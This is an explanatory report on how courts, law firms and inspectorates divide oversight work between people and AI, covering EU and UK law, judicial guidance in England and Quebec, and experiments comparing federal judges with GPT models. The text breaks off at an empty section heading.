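# Dividing legal and institutional oversight between people and AI

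## What it means to divide oversight work between people and AI

Oversight work means checking whether people, firms or documents meet a legal standard, and deciding what happens as a result. Judges, tax auditors and food inspectors do this work, as do lawyers who review a contract before a client signs it. AI systems can now do parts of it, and in some settings all of it. An institution that uses one has to decide which parts the system does and which stay with people.

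A court can grant a plaintiff a default judgment when the defendant never answers the claim. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends its staff as many as 30,000 requests for these judgments in debt cases each year. Some come from debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid consumer debts and sue to collect them. California law lists what a debt buyer's papers must show. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the court's judges and attorneys to turn that list into seven requirements that a clerk can mark as satisfied or not satisfied. For the requirement on the debt's age, the complaint must state the date of the last payment, a sworn declaration must support that date with evidence, and the plaintiff must have filed within four years of it. The court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each file,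 which runs to about 55 pages.

Even this one checklist item involves several kinds of work. The clerk finds the facts by searching account statements for a payment date, then applies the rule by counting four years forward. Sometimes the rule leaves a question open, as when the complaint gives one date and a statement suggests another, and the clerk must weigh whether the evidence still supports the claim. Someone then decides whether to grant the judgment, someone gives reasons that the parties can read, and someone answers for the result if it is wrong.

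Engineers have long divided automated work in a similar way. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that a designer can automate four classes of function, each to a different extent: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. They warned that automation changes the human operator's work as well as reducing it, and can create new demands for coordination. Their scheme covers the clerk's search, the counting of years and the ruling fairly well. It omits giving reasons and answering for the result, which in law are often what the losing side cares about most.

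The steps are also less separate than they look in a list. A clerk who reads only the pages an AI system has selected will decide based on the facts as the system found them. Giving the search to the system therefore also gives it some of the decision, even if the clerk is formally responsible for it.

### Five arrangements

An arrangement is a fixed way of splitting one task between an AI system and a person. Five arrangements cover most of what courts, law firms and inspectorates have tried.

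| Arrangement | Example | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts and a lawyer checks | An AI system writes a memo on whether a contract clause is enforceable | Verifies the authorities, corrects the text, signs it |
| AI examines the file and a reviewer rules on each point | An AI system marks each requirement for a default judgment and cites the page | Accepts or changes each mark |
| AI gives a risk score and an official decides | A score estimates the chance that a defendant will miss a court date | Decides on release, with the score as one input |
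| AI chooses what inspectors examine, or values it for them | A model picks the tax returns to audit, or estimates what a house is worth | Audits the chosen returns, or corrects the estimate |
| The system decides alone and people hear the appeals | A computer issues a fine from a speed camera's reading | Hears the drivers who object |

The rows differ in how many steps the machine performs and in whether a person sees every case. A judge who uses a risk score still considers each defendant. A tax inspector never opens the returns that the model did not flag, so the model in effect decides those cases. When the system decides alone, a person gets involved only if somebody complains.

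The legal position of the human also differs. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (ADM is automated decision-making), Goldenfein separates rules that require a human as final decision-maker, as operator of a system, or as an input to a supply chain. Each form changes the person's relation to the organisation that controls the machine, and their share of the blame when it fails. Goldenfein therefore objects to treating "human oversight" as one thing, and the table supports this objection. Goldenfein also claims that empirical studies consistently find that human oversight does not improve system performance. That is probably too sweeping, since people in the Los Angeles trial who could see the AI's marks were slightly more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, though the differences could be due to chance.

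### The basic terms

AI augments a person's work when it helps and the person still decides, as when a clerk reads the AI's marks and then rules. It replaces the person when its output takes effect without anyone deciding the individual case, as with the camera fine. The same system can do both, depending on how broadly the task is defined. For *Augmented Lawyering*, Armour, Parnham and Sako interviewed more than fifty professionals in the United Kingdom about AI in legal services and surveyed lawyers there. They concluded that the technology replaces people in some tasks and thereby augments the lawyers who use the results. A program that sorts documents replaces the junior lawyer who used to read them all and augments the senior lawyer who argues the case. They also found lawyers in a newer role, working with data scientists and project managers to specify such systems and review their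 output.

Researchers sometimes also use "augmentation" to mean a measured gain. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) count any improvement over the person alone as human augmentation, and reserve "synergy" for a team that does better than either the person or the AI alone. Suppose a clerk is right on 80 files in 100 and the AI on 85. If the two together are right on 90, that is synergy. If they are right on 83, that is human augmentation but not synergy, because the AI alone would have done better.

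All such scores need a ground truth, the best available record of the right answer. For the Los Angeles files, Worledge and colleagues had three trained law students read each case separately and took the majority view on each requirement. They could have used the court's past rulings, but staff who were short of time had made those, and an AI that matched them would have repeated their mistakes. Ground truth is easier to establish for some legal questions than others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that a missed court date is a fairly clear benchmark, whereas the correctness of a legal opinion or the right sum in damages is intrinsically hard to measure.

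Accuracy alone can mislead when defects are rare. If 10 files in 100 are defective, a clerk who approves every file is right 90 times but finds no defects. Two further measures address this. Recall is the share of defects that the checker finds, and precision is the share of flagged files that are defective. A clerk who flags 16 of those 100 files, 8 of them correctly, has a recall of 80% and a precision of 50%. Raising recall often lowers precision, because a stricter clerk usually finds more defects but also raises more false alarms.

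The last two terms, override and automation bias, describe how people respond to an AI's advice. An override is a decision to depart from the AI's recommendation. A judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score has overridden the AI, and may be right or wrong to do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. For example, a clerk ticks "satisfied" because the AI did, without opening the page where the date should be. Automation bias makes a low number of overrides hard to interpret, because it could mean that the AI is nearly always right or that people aren't checking its recommendations.

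### From risk scores to language models

The oldest of these tools are actuarial. An actuarial risk score is little more than a weighted sum of recorded facts, such as age and previous convictions, which researchers choose based on theory and earlier studies. The Level of Service Inventory–Revised, which probation services use worldwide, dates from the 1990s, and its makers offered it as a systematic alternative to a clinician's impression. The better-known American scores, including those that judges see before deciding on pretrial release, are closely related. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one real-world use of advanced machine learning for predicting crime, at the Pennsylvania parole board. Much of the literature on "AI" in criminal courts is therefore about scores that an official could calculate by hand.

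Machine learning entered legal practice mainly through work with documents. In litigation, each side may have to search enormous collections for material relevant to the dispute, a stage called discovery. With technology-assisted review, lawyers label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a program uses the labels to rank the rest. In 2021, Armour and colleagues described similar methods in contract analysis and legal research. These systems needed many labelled examples, which were expensive to assemble, so they were worth the expense only when a firm had a lot of similar material to review.

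Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to read and write language, loosened that constraint after ChatGPT made them widely available in late 2022. A user can give an LLM an unfamiliar kind of file, state the legal test in ordinary words, and get an answer with reasons. This made it practical for offices that could never have built their own systems to use AI to draft documents and check files against each requirement.

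AI models have improved so quickly that any trial of them has to be read with its date in mind. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first of 74 models on its general index (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) announced a configuration of GPT-6 Astra with settings, tools and context for professional legal work.

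The top three models on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, scored between 88% and 89% as of 1 October 2026, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*. Full research questions are harder. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 413 open-ended questions about United States law, and counted an answer as correct only if it contained every required element and every cited authority passed verification. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned about 85% of the available marks but got only 42.9% of the questions fully right. Without search tools it got 8.7% fully right, so it relied mostly on finding and reading the law rather than remembering it. All thirteen models did worse on questions that required reconciling several or conflicting authorities.

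Those models date from February to June 2026, and later ones have also reached the top of the table. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) lists its November update among the top performers on the same benchmark. But the questions all have objective answers, so the scores mostly measure how well a model finds and applies the law. They are much less useful for judging how it would handle cases where a clerk or judge has to weigh what the rule leaves open.

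The model used in a study dates it better than the year of publication does. Worledge and colleagues published in July 2026, but their assistant ran on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released in April 2025. Results about the AI's accuracy may be out of date within months, but results about how people and AI combine seem to last longer. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI and found the same overall pattern as in their earlier review of mostly older systems, which had included almost none of those papers. People did better with AI than without it, but the combination still fell short of the better of the two alone.

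### Three questions to keep apart

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi organise their review of criminal risk scores around three questions: how good the AI is, whether it is better than the person, and what happens to decisions when the person uses it. They use notation to distinguish these questions. Let *Y* be the outcome to predict, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date. The AI computes a prediction *f*(*X*) from recorded facts *X*. The judge forms a prediction *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), which depends on the same facts, on information *U* missing from the data, such as expressions of remorse, and on noise *ε*, such as the judge's fatigue. The judge then makes a decision *D*, and may weigh deterrence or retribution as well as the prediction.

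How good the AI is depends on how close *f*(*X*) comes to *Y*, which a developer can measure without involving a judge. Whether it beats the judge also depends on *g*. A mediocre score will beat a judge whose noise outweighs the value of their extra information, but it will lose to a judge who uses that information well. To measure the effect of advice, researchers have to compare judges' decisions, *D*, with and without the score. Judges may ignore an accurate score, or follow it in exactly the cases where they knew something it left out.

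Whether people and AI do better together can depend on the task. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review discusses an experiment that used the same interface and pool of participants for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People working alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds. When they saw the AI's predictions, they scored 69% on the reviews, worse than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, better than either alone. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the AI's accuracy, which was the same in both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that people who are weaker than the AI at a task are also poor at judging when to trust it.

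Dyevre and Shahvaroughi repeat a comparison with drug trials. Early phases establish basic safety, middle phases test the drug against a placebo or the current treatment, and late phases measure what happens to patients. A vendor that has only a benchmark score is still in the early phase. Academic studies also have gaps. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in *AutoAnalysis* also measured the AI working alone. The rest can show that AI helped the person, but not whether the person improved on what the AI would have done alone.

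Whether a team of a person and an AI should be judged against the AI alone or against the unaided person depends on what the law allows. If an office is free to replace the human reviewer, it would need a reason other than accuracy to keep a team that scores below the AI alone. If a statute or constitution reserves the decision for a person, the AI cannot decide alone, so it is enough for the team to do better than the unaided person.

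## Deciding what must stay with a person whatever the accuracy

A more accurate machine does not change a law that reserves a decision for a person, so an office has to read the law before it measures accuracy. Most such laws reserve only certain steps, typically the ruling and the reasons for it, and leave the office free to organise the rest. Rules also differ in force. The European Union's will bind both courts and software vendors, while the Quebec courts have given their judges recommendations.

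### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, does not ban AI from the courtroom, but it classes certain uses as high-risk and attaches duties to them. Recital 61, in the Act's explanatory preamble, includes in that class any system meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. It adds that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties by themselves, and the operative articles contain no separate ban on automated judgments. The Act is mostly written on the assumption that a judge decides, and it regulates the tools the judge uses.

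The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of systems inside and outside the high-risk class. A system that drafts decisions in small claims, or orders to pay an undisputed debt, is high-risk and qualifies for no exemption, because it contributes so directly to the ruling. A tool that drafted default judgments like those in Los Angeles would probably be treated the same way in Europe. Systems that transcribe hearings, or build a chronology from the evidence without drawing conclusions, fall outside the class. So does a keyword search of a database, but a system that reads the facts of a case and picks the precedents that fit them is high-risk.

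Exemptions also depend on whether the person or the AI does the work first. A tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual points the draft seems to miss can qualify for an exemption, because it improves work a person has already completed. A system that recommends whether a claim is admissible gets no exemption, even if court staff later review the recommendation. Vendors can't gain an exemption by splitting a product into modules, since the Commission would assess the modules together if their joint output may influence the decision.

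These examples come from draft guidelines that were open for comment until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Even a final version would not be binding. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

Under the current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the vendor of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. The vendor must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the court or agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the competence,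 training and authority to do it.

A court would need a screen on which the judge can reject the output, documentation of the system's known weaknesses, and a trained overseer. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticizes the Act for concentrating on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of automation bias. A clerk in a hurry, for example, may know about the bias but have no time to resist it.

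Courts have until 2 December 2027 to prepare for the EU's high-risk duties. That date applies to AI in justice and the other uses on the same list, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The EU delayed them partly because technical standards were late.

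Much inspection work will fall outside these duties. Recital 59 keeps the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities out of the Act's law-enforcement category, so Article 14 will often not apply to a model that picks tax returns for audit. *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law* points out that the Act also does not directly address how public bodies may use AI in discretionary decisions, or how they can give reasons for a decision that came from an opaque model. Data protection law is often the more important limit on these bodies.

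### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract makes the automated decision necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Companies do not have this right, because the GDPR protects only people. A separate directive covers police and criminal justice.

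Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an office cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee give token approval to each result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data.

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. A narrower reading would have left a gap in protection, because the agency could deny having decided anything and the bank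 could not explain how the score worked.

The *SCHUFA* judgment set no percentage for "strongly", but an office can still apply its logic to its own records by counting how often officials followed the system's recommendations against people. The ruling depended on the score's role in the outcome, so a score that officials always follow may count as the decision even if it is accurate. A benefits office that buys scores about individuals would be unwise to assume that the ruling applies only to banks.

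The United Kingdom has since rewritten its own version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act permits more automated decisions than the old law did, but the test still determines when an organisation has to inform the person and let them make representations and obtain human intervention. The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can add detail by regulation. An office that relied on its human step would probably want records of what the official looked at and how often officials reached a different answer from the system's, since a log of clicks would be weak evidence.

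### What courts tell their own judges

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) advises individual judges and their staff. The judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (October 2026) guides the senior judges and officials who adopt tools, and commits them to AI that supports judicial decisions without replacing them. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the statement prohibits AI from determining outcomes or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. A passage quoted by Rose (2026) in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* also requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output that goes into judicial work.

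Judges in Quebec are told not to use generative AI if doing so would have the purpose or effect of determining the outcome, assessing credibility, interpreting contested facts or formulating the reasons. The rule appears in the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, a common text that the province's four chief judges signed on 31 August 2026. They call its contents recommendations, but some of the wording, including this rule, is stricter than that. In March, La Presse had reported that a judge's decision cited nonexistent case law, which raised the suspicion that AI had helped write it. The episode added urgency to work on the rules, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026).

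The table compares both courts' rules with the Commission's draft examples. The European column shows how the AI Act would classify a tool, not whether a judge may use it.

| Step | England and Wales | Quebec | EU draft examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising documents or testimony | Potentially useful, with care over accuracy | Strictly descriptive summaries only, which the judge checks against the source | Selecting the key arguments may make a tool high-risk |
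| Building a chronology | Courts have piloted it | Only from items the judge has already identified | Outside the high-risk class |
| Correcting or rephrasing text | No specific rule for judgments; courts have piloted plain-language writing | Allowed for the judge's own texts, but not for draft judgments | Proofreading a judgment is exempt if the content stays the same |
| Legal research | Not recommended, except as a reminder of law the judge would recognise | Finding information in a specified, closed source | Ordinary search is outside the class or exempt; matching precedents to the facts is high-risk |
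| Weighing evidence | AI may not displace the judge | AI must not do it | High-risk |
| Writing the reasons | AI may not displace the judge's reasoning | AI must not write any part of the analysis | High-risk, but lawful with oversight |

The row on correcting text is easy to misread. News coverage of the Quebec guidelines listed revising and translating among the permitted uses, but the guidelines exclude draft judgments from both, and those are most of the writing a judge would want help with. Part of the reason is confidentiality. Quebec's judges have no approved, secure tool, and the guidelines advise them not to give any AI tool a draft judgment or notes on a pending case. That limit could loosen if the courts acquire their own tool. *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025) describes a closed trial in which about 20 judges could use AI for research, translation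 and draft judgments, but not for deciding or deliberating.

The limit on reasoning has a different basis. The Quebec judges hold that judging is an exclusively human act, so no improvement in the technology would justify giving it to a machine. The English guidance recommends against using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That argument, made in October 2025, is about accuracy, and it weakens every few months as models improve. The later position statement does not depend on it.

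Quebec's drafters also tried to separate two kinds of selection. Descriptive selection reports what someone said or wrote, and in what order, in a form the judge can verify at the source. Normative selection determines what is relevant, decisive or credible, and the guidelines leave that to the judge alone. The distinction is sensible but hard to maintain, because every summary leaves something out, and choosing what to leave out involves a view of what matters. England tells judges that they must always read the underlying documents, which protects them from a bad summary but loses much of the time a summary would save. *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use* reports that the Australian state's guidelines similarly permit judges to use court-approved tools for legal research and summaries, but not as a substitute for reading or hearing the evidence.

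Judges in England and Wales generally don't have to disclose the research or preparation behind a judgment, including any use of AI, so parties would often not know whether a judge had followed these rules. Quebec's guidelines end with an optional checklist in which judges ask themselves whether their use of AI could withstand being explained to a colleague, reviewed by an institution and disclosed to the public.

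### Lawyers and expert witnesses

Lawyers have more freedom than judges to delegate work to AI, but they remain responsible for all of it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the existing duties of competence, supervision and candour to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, a lawyer may not rely on AI alone for tasks that call for professional judgment, and must check the analysis and citations in anything submitted to a court.

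For other work, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set, by reading those contracts and comparing them with the summaries, they need not read every contract in the larger set. For a lawyer, testing the tool can therefore sometimes replace the check of every output that an English judge has to make. The tool's accuracy affects how much work the duty requires of the lawyer, who remains responsible.

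In England the debate is mainly about delegation. Conducting litigation is a reserved activity under the Legal Services Act 2007, so only authorised people may do it. In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, a senior employee without a practising certificate had done much of the work on a case. The High Court held that supervision by a solicitor did not make this lawful, but the Court of Appeal held that an unauthorised person may carry out the tasks if an authorised person keeps responsibility and properly directs, supervises and controls the work. It left the practical detail to the regulators, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority is reviewing its guidance.

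*Mazur* was about human staff. Akber Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's technology and law committee, asks in the Law Gazette what happens when an AI system chooses the next procedural step, writes the pleading and triggers the filing while a solicitor glances at the result. The solicitor's name is on the file, but it is unclear whether the solicitor is conducting the litigation. The 2007 Act does not define when a tool has taken over. Until the regulator gives clearer guidance, a firm would be safest if a solicitor chose each procedural step and could show what they had checked before filing.

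Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert's opinion must help the court, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods that the expert has reliably applied. A party might avoid those conditions by submitting a program's output without calling an expert. Proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would apply the same conditions to the output, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. It would not reserve any role for a person, since reliable machine evidence could be admitted without an expert.

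The proposal has not become law, and its prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the definition of AI have held up the judiciary's work on AI rules, and that officials are moving towards shelving it. For now, judges have to work with the existing rules, including Rule 901, under which a party can authenticate the output of a process or system by showing that it produces accurate results. England may take a different approach. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, recommended that the use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports be declared to the court.

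### Are there good reasons to reserve decisions?

Where the law does not address whether a person must decide, or only offers advice, an office has to rely on the reasons for keeping a person. Courts most often cite accountability in their policies. Somebody must answer for a wrong ruling, and nobody can discipline an AI system or remove it from office. The Quebec guidelines therefore forbid judges to blame an error on the tool.

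However, a person can sign work without controlling it. Datoo compares a lawyer who does this with AI work to a fuse, which is there to absorb the failure and does not direct the current. The comparison fits any office where one person signs more files than anyone could read. Responsibility helps only if the responsible person has the time, knowledge and authority to refuse. Even then, accountability alone does not require a human decision in every case. A tax authority that corrects its computer's mistakes and compensates the people affected answers for those mistakes, even if no official looked at the original file.

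The right to a hearing is more demanding, because people who put their case want someone who can understand it and be persuaded by it. Many would not count typing into a program as a hearing. Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court justice, has argued that AI should never displace the fundamentally human role of judging (Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*). Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe, Europe's human rights organisation, would always guarantee effective access to a human judge.

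But a hearing that comes years late is worth little. The UK government has announced AI tools for judges to tackle record backlogs, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026). Scottish Legal News reports that the planned pilot in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases, includes analysing case material and legal research. The judges' own guidance expresses doubts about using AI for those tasks, at least when the AI is a public chatbot. In a May 2026 speech excerpted in Inner Temple Library's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026), the head of civil justice in England and Wales predicted that AI would deliver justice more quickly and at more proportionate cost.

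Overload is a good reason to automate work that nobody wants to contest. In a default judgment case, there is usually no one to hear. But some defendants never received the claim, and one who later brings proof of this needs a person with the power to reopen the case. The right to a hearing therefore supports giving anyone who asks quick access to a human more than it supports requiring a human to open every file.

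Another reason to keep a decision with a person is that a court owes the losing side an explanation. The stated reasons should be the ones that produced the result, or an appeal against them is pointless. An LLM can write fluent reasons for either outcome, so a judge who decides first and then asks for supporting text may get something closer to an advocate's argument than an explanation. Human judges can rationalise too, and in many courts clerks have long written first drafts. Legal systems accept those drafts because the judge adopts the text and takes responsibility for it on appeal, and in principle a judge could do the same with an AI's draft.

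The more practical worry is that an AI draft anchors a judge who reads it before analyzing the case, so the judge edits the draft's conclusion without having reached their own. One item on Quebec's checklist is whether the judge worked out an analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. A court that permitted AI drafts could adopt that safeguard even if it rejected the rest of the guidelines.

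Finally, a person can see when a rule does not fit a case. English administrative law protects this ability. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the House of Lords held that an official with discretion may follow a policy but must stay willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A system that applied the policy to everyone, with no way to raise an exception, would breach that requirement however accurate it was.

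The freedom to depart from a rule also allows two judges to treat identical cases differently, and fatigue or mood can influence a departure as easily as sympathy can. Experiments comparing judges with LLMs have begun to address how often judges depart from rules for good reasons. If most departures turned out to be noise, this freedom would be a much weaker reason to keep a person in routine cases. It is not a reason where the law leaves no discretion, as when a clerk counts four years from a date.

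### A test for each step

An office can combine these rules into five questions, and should ask them separately about each step of a task, because a single answer for the whole task will usually be wrong. Under Quebec's checklist, an answer of "uncertain" is a reason not to use AI, and the same caution makes sense for the first three questions.

1. Does a statute, court rule or professional duty name who must take this step? If so, that person takes it, and AI can at most prepare the material.
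2. Does the step settle a disputed fact, assess credibility, exercise a discretion or give the reasons for a ruling? In a court, treat it as reserved even if the local policy is only a recommendation. Elsewhere, check what the statute requires.
3. Does the final outcome nearly always follow the AI's output? If so, treat the output as the decision, whatever the office calls it, and find the law that permits an automated decision of that kind.
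4. If the office relies on a human check, can the reviewer compare the output with the source, and do they have the time and authority to reject it? If not, the office should plan as though the step had no human in it.
5. Can the person affected reach a human who is able to change the result? Without such a route, the office should not automate a step that could go against them.

If the first three answers are no, the law does not reserve the step for a person, and the office can divide it between people and AI according to accuracy and cost. The answers to the fourth and fifth questions set conditions on that division.

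The Los Angeles files can illustrate the test, although the European and Quebec rules do not bind that court. An AI may find the date of the last payment, since a reviewer can verify it on the cited page, and may count four years forward from it. Choosing between conflicting dates means weighing evidence, so a person must do that, as well as make the ruling and give any reasons for it.

The third question is the most likely to change this division. If staff accept the AI's marks in almost every file and judgment follows automatically from the marks, the AI is in effect deciding the cases. The court should then either make sure staff actually check the marks or ask whether the law allows it to go without a human check. A tax office, by contrast, can usually let AI choose which returns to audit, because selection alone does not determine what anyone owes. The tax bill that follows an audit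 does, so the office has to ask the same questions about that step.

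## Measuring the person alone and the AI alone

Once an office knows which steps the law leaves open, it can compare how well its staff and the AI do them. Often the vendor supplies an accuracy score for the AI, but the office has never measured its own staff, so its managers compare the AI with an imaginary reviewer who makes no mistakes. They might reject an AI that misses 10% of defective files when their clerks miss 25%. An office can also make the opposite mistake and buy a system because it is right 95% of the time, without learning that its experienced staff are right 98% of the time.

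Before it divides the work, the office needs to measure how well the person and the AI each perform alone. It can then tell which of them should decide by default, and how well a combined arrangement would have to perform to beat either one alone.

### Running a fair test

The person and the AI should work on the same cases, preferably a random sample of the office's own, since a vendor's examples may be unusually tidy. They should have the same information. If a clerk can read a handwritten note that the scanner cut off, the difference in their results will partly reflect the scanner's error. Graders should not know who wrote which answer, and someone should decide on the right answers before the test begins. Otherwise, a confident, well-written answer may persuade a grader that it is right.

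These conditions are hard to meet. *LEXam* (2025), a collection of questions from 340 law exams, tested people on some of its open-ended questions but concluded that their scores could not be fairly compared with those of AI models. Law students write short answers under time pressure, and the models had no such limit. The AI grader's instructions were also designed around answers written by models, and its scores matched experts' views less well when a person had written the answer. Multiple-choice questions avoid the grading problem. On 30 of them about Swiss law, a jurist with doctoral-level training appeared to do better than the reasoning models tested, but that result comes from one jurist and from models that date from 2025 or earlier.

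The person and the AI can be tested with different amounts of time. Los Angeles court attorneys spend about four minutes on a default judgment file, so a court considering replacing them would need to know their accuracy at four minutes. Giving a few attorneys an hour per file would also help. If their errors disappeared, the cause was haste, and the court could hire more staff instead of buying an AI system. If the errors remained, the attorneys had probably misunderstood the requirement, and training might be cheaper than more staff or an AI system.

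### Federal judges, GPT-4o and GPT-5

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges and 91 law students had already decided in experiments by Spamann and Klöhn. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes. The question was whether the law required his help to have been "specifically directed" at those crimes. Some participants received a precedent that supported the conviction, and others one that supported reversing it. The experimenters also varied the defendant's character. In one version he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in the other he ridiculed the tribunal.

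GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, as did about 91% of the students but only about 40% of the judges. Across all versions, the defendant's character influenced the judges, and the precedent had no statistically significant effect on them. The reverse was true for GPT-4o and the students.

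None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so those reasons alone would not have revealed its influence. The experimenters detected it by changing the defendant's character while keeping the law the same. An office can test its staff and an AI system the same way without knowing the right answer. It can change a fact that should not matter, such as a debtor's occupation, and count how often the result changes.

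The comparison was not quite fair. GPT-4o could not take in a trial judgment of about 164,000 words, so Posner and Saran gave it summaries of the judgment and the precedent, and these summaries may have left out some of the cues about the defendant. When they reran the experiment on newer models that could read the full texts, some did respond to sympathy, though not always in the same direction. In 12 of 14 reruns, the model still decided more like the students than like the judges. The precedent was also persuasive rather than binding, so a judge who rejected it was not necessarily wrong.

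A later experiment used a more ordinary dispute, with a correct answer set in advance. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A passenger was severely injured in a car her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

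The answer depended on where the court sat. Wyoming applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people lived. The experimenters also varied which of the two people was more sympathetic, but this had no statistically significant effect on the judges or on GPT-5.

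| Version of the case | Law counted as correct | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 runs that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming court, accident in Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming court, accident in Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota court, both lived in Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota court, both lived in Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

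GPT-5 followed the law in 100% of its runs, and the judges did so in 52% of their decisions. The model read the same documents as the judges, so the comparison is cleaner than the one in the war crimes case. But its 200 runs all came from one model, so they show how stable its answers are rather than how 200 different judges would behave. The judges' figures are also uncertain, especially for Wyoming, where 10 of 13 is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 95%.

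Judges did worst when the right answer would have cut the plaintiff's damages. They chose Nebraska law 69% of the time, although it was correct in only 54% of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that judges disliked the cap on damages, but concede that the sample is too small to be sure. The two Wyoming judges who wrongly avoided Kansas law both relied on a public policy exception to the rule, which fits this suggestion.

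The choice of model also made a large difference. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92% and GPT-4o 90%, but GPT-4.1 scored only 50%. GPT-4.1 was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming, so it must have applied the law of the parties' home state in every run, even where the rule pointed to the place of the accident. A model can therefore be consistent and still get every case of a certain kind wrong. The Los Angeles court's assistant ran on the same model and did well on a different task, so a poor result on one legal question does not rule a model out for another.

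### What counts as correct under a rule and under a standard

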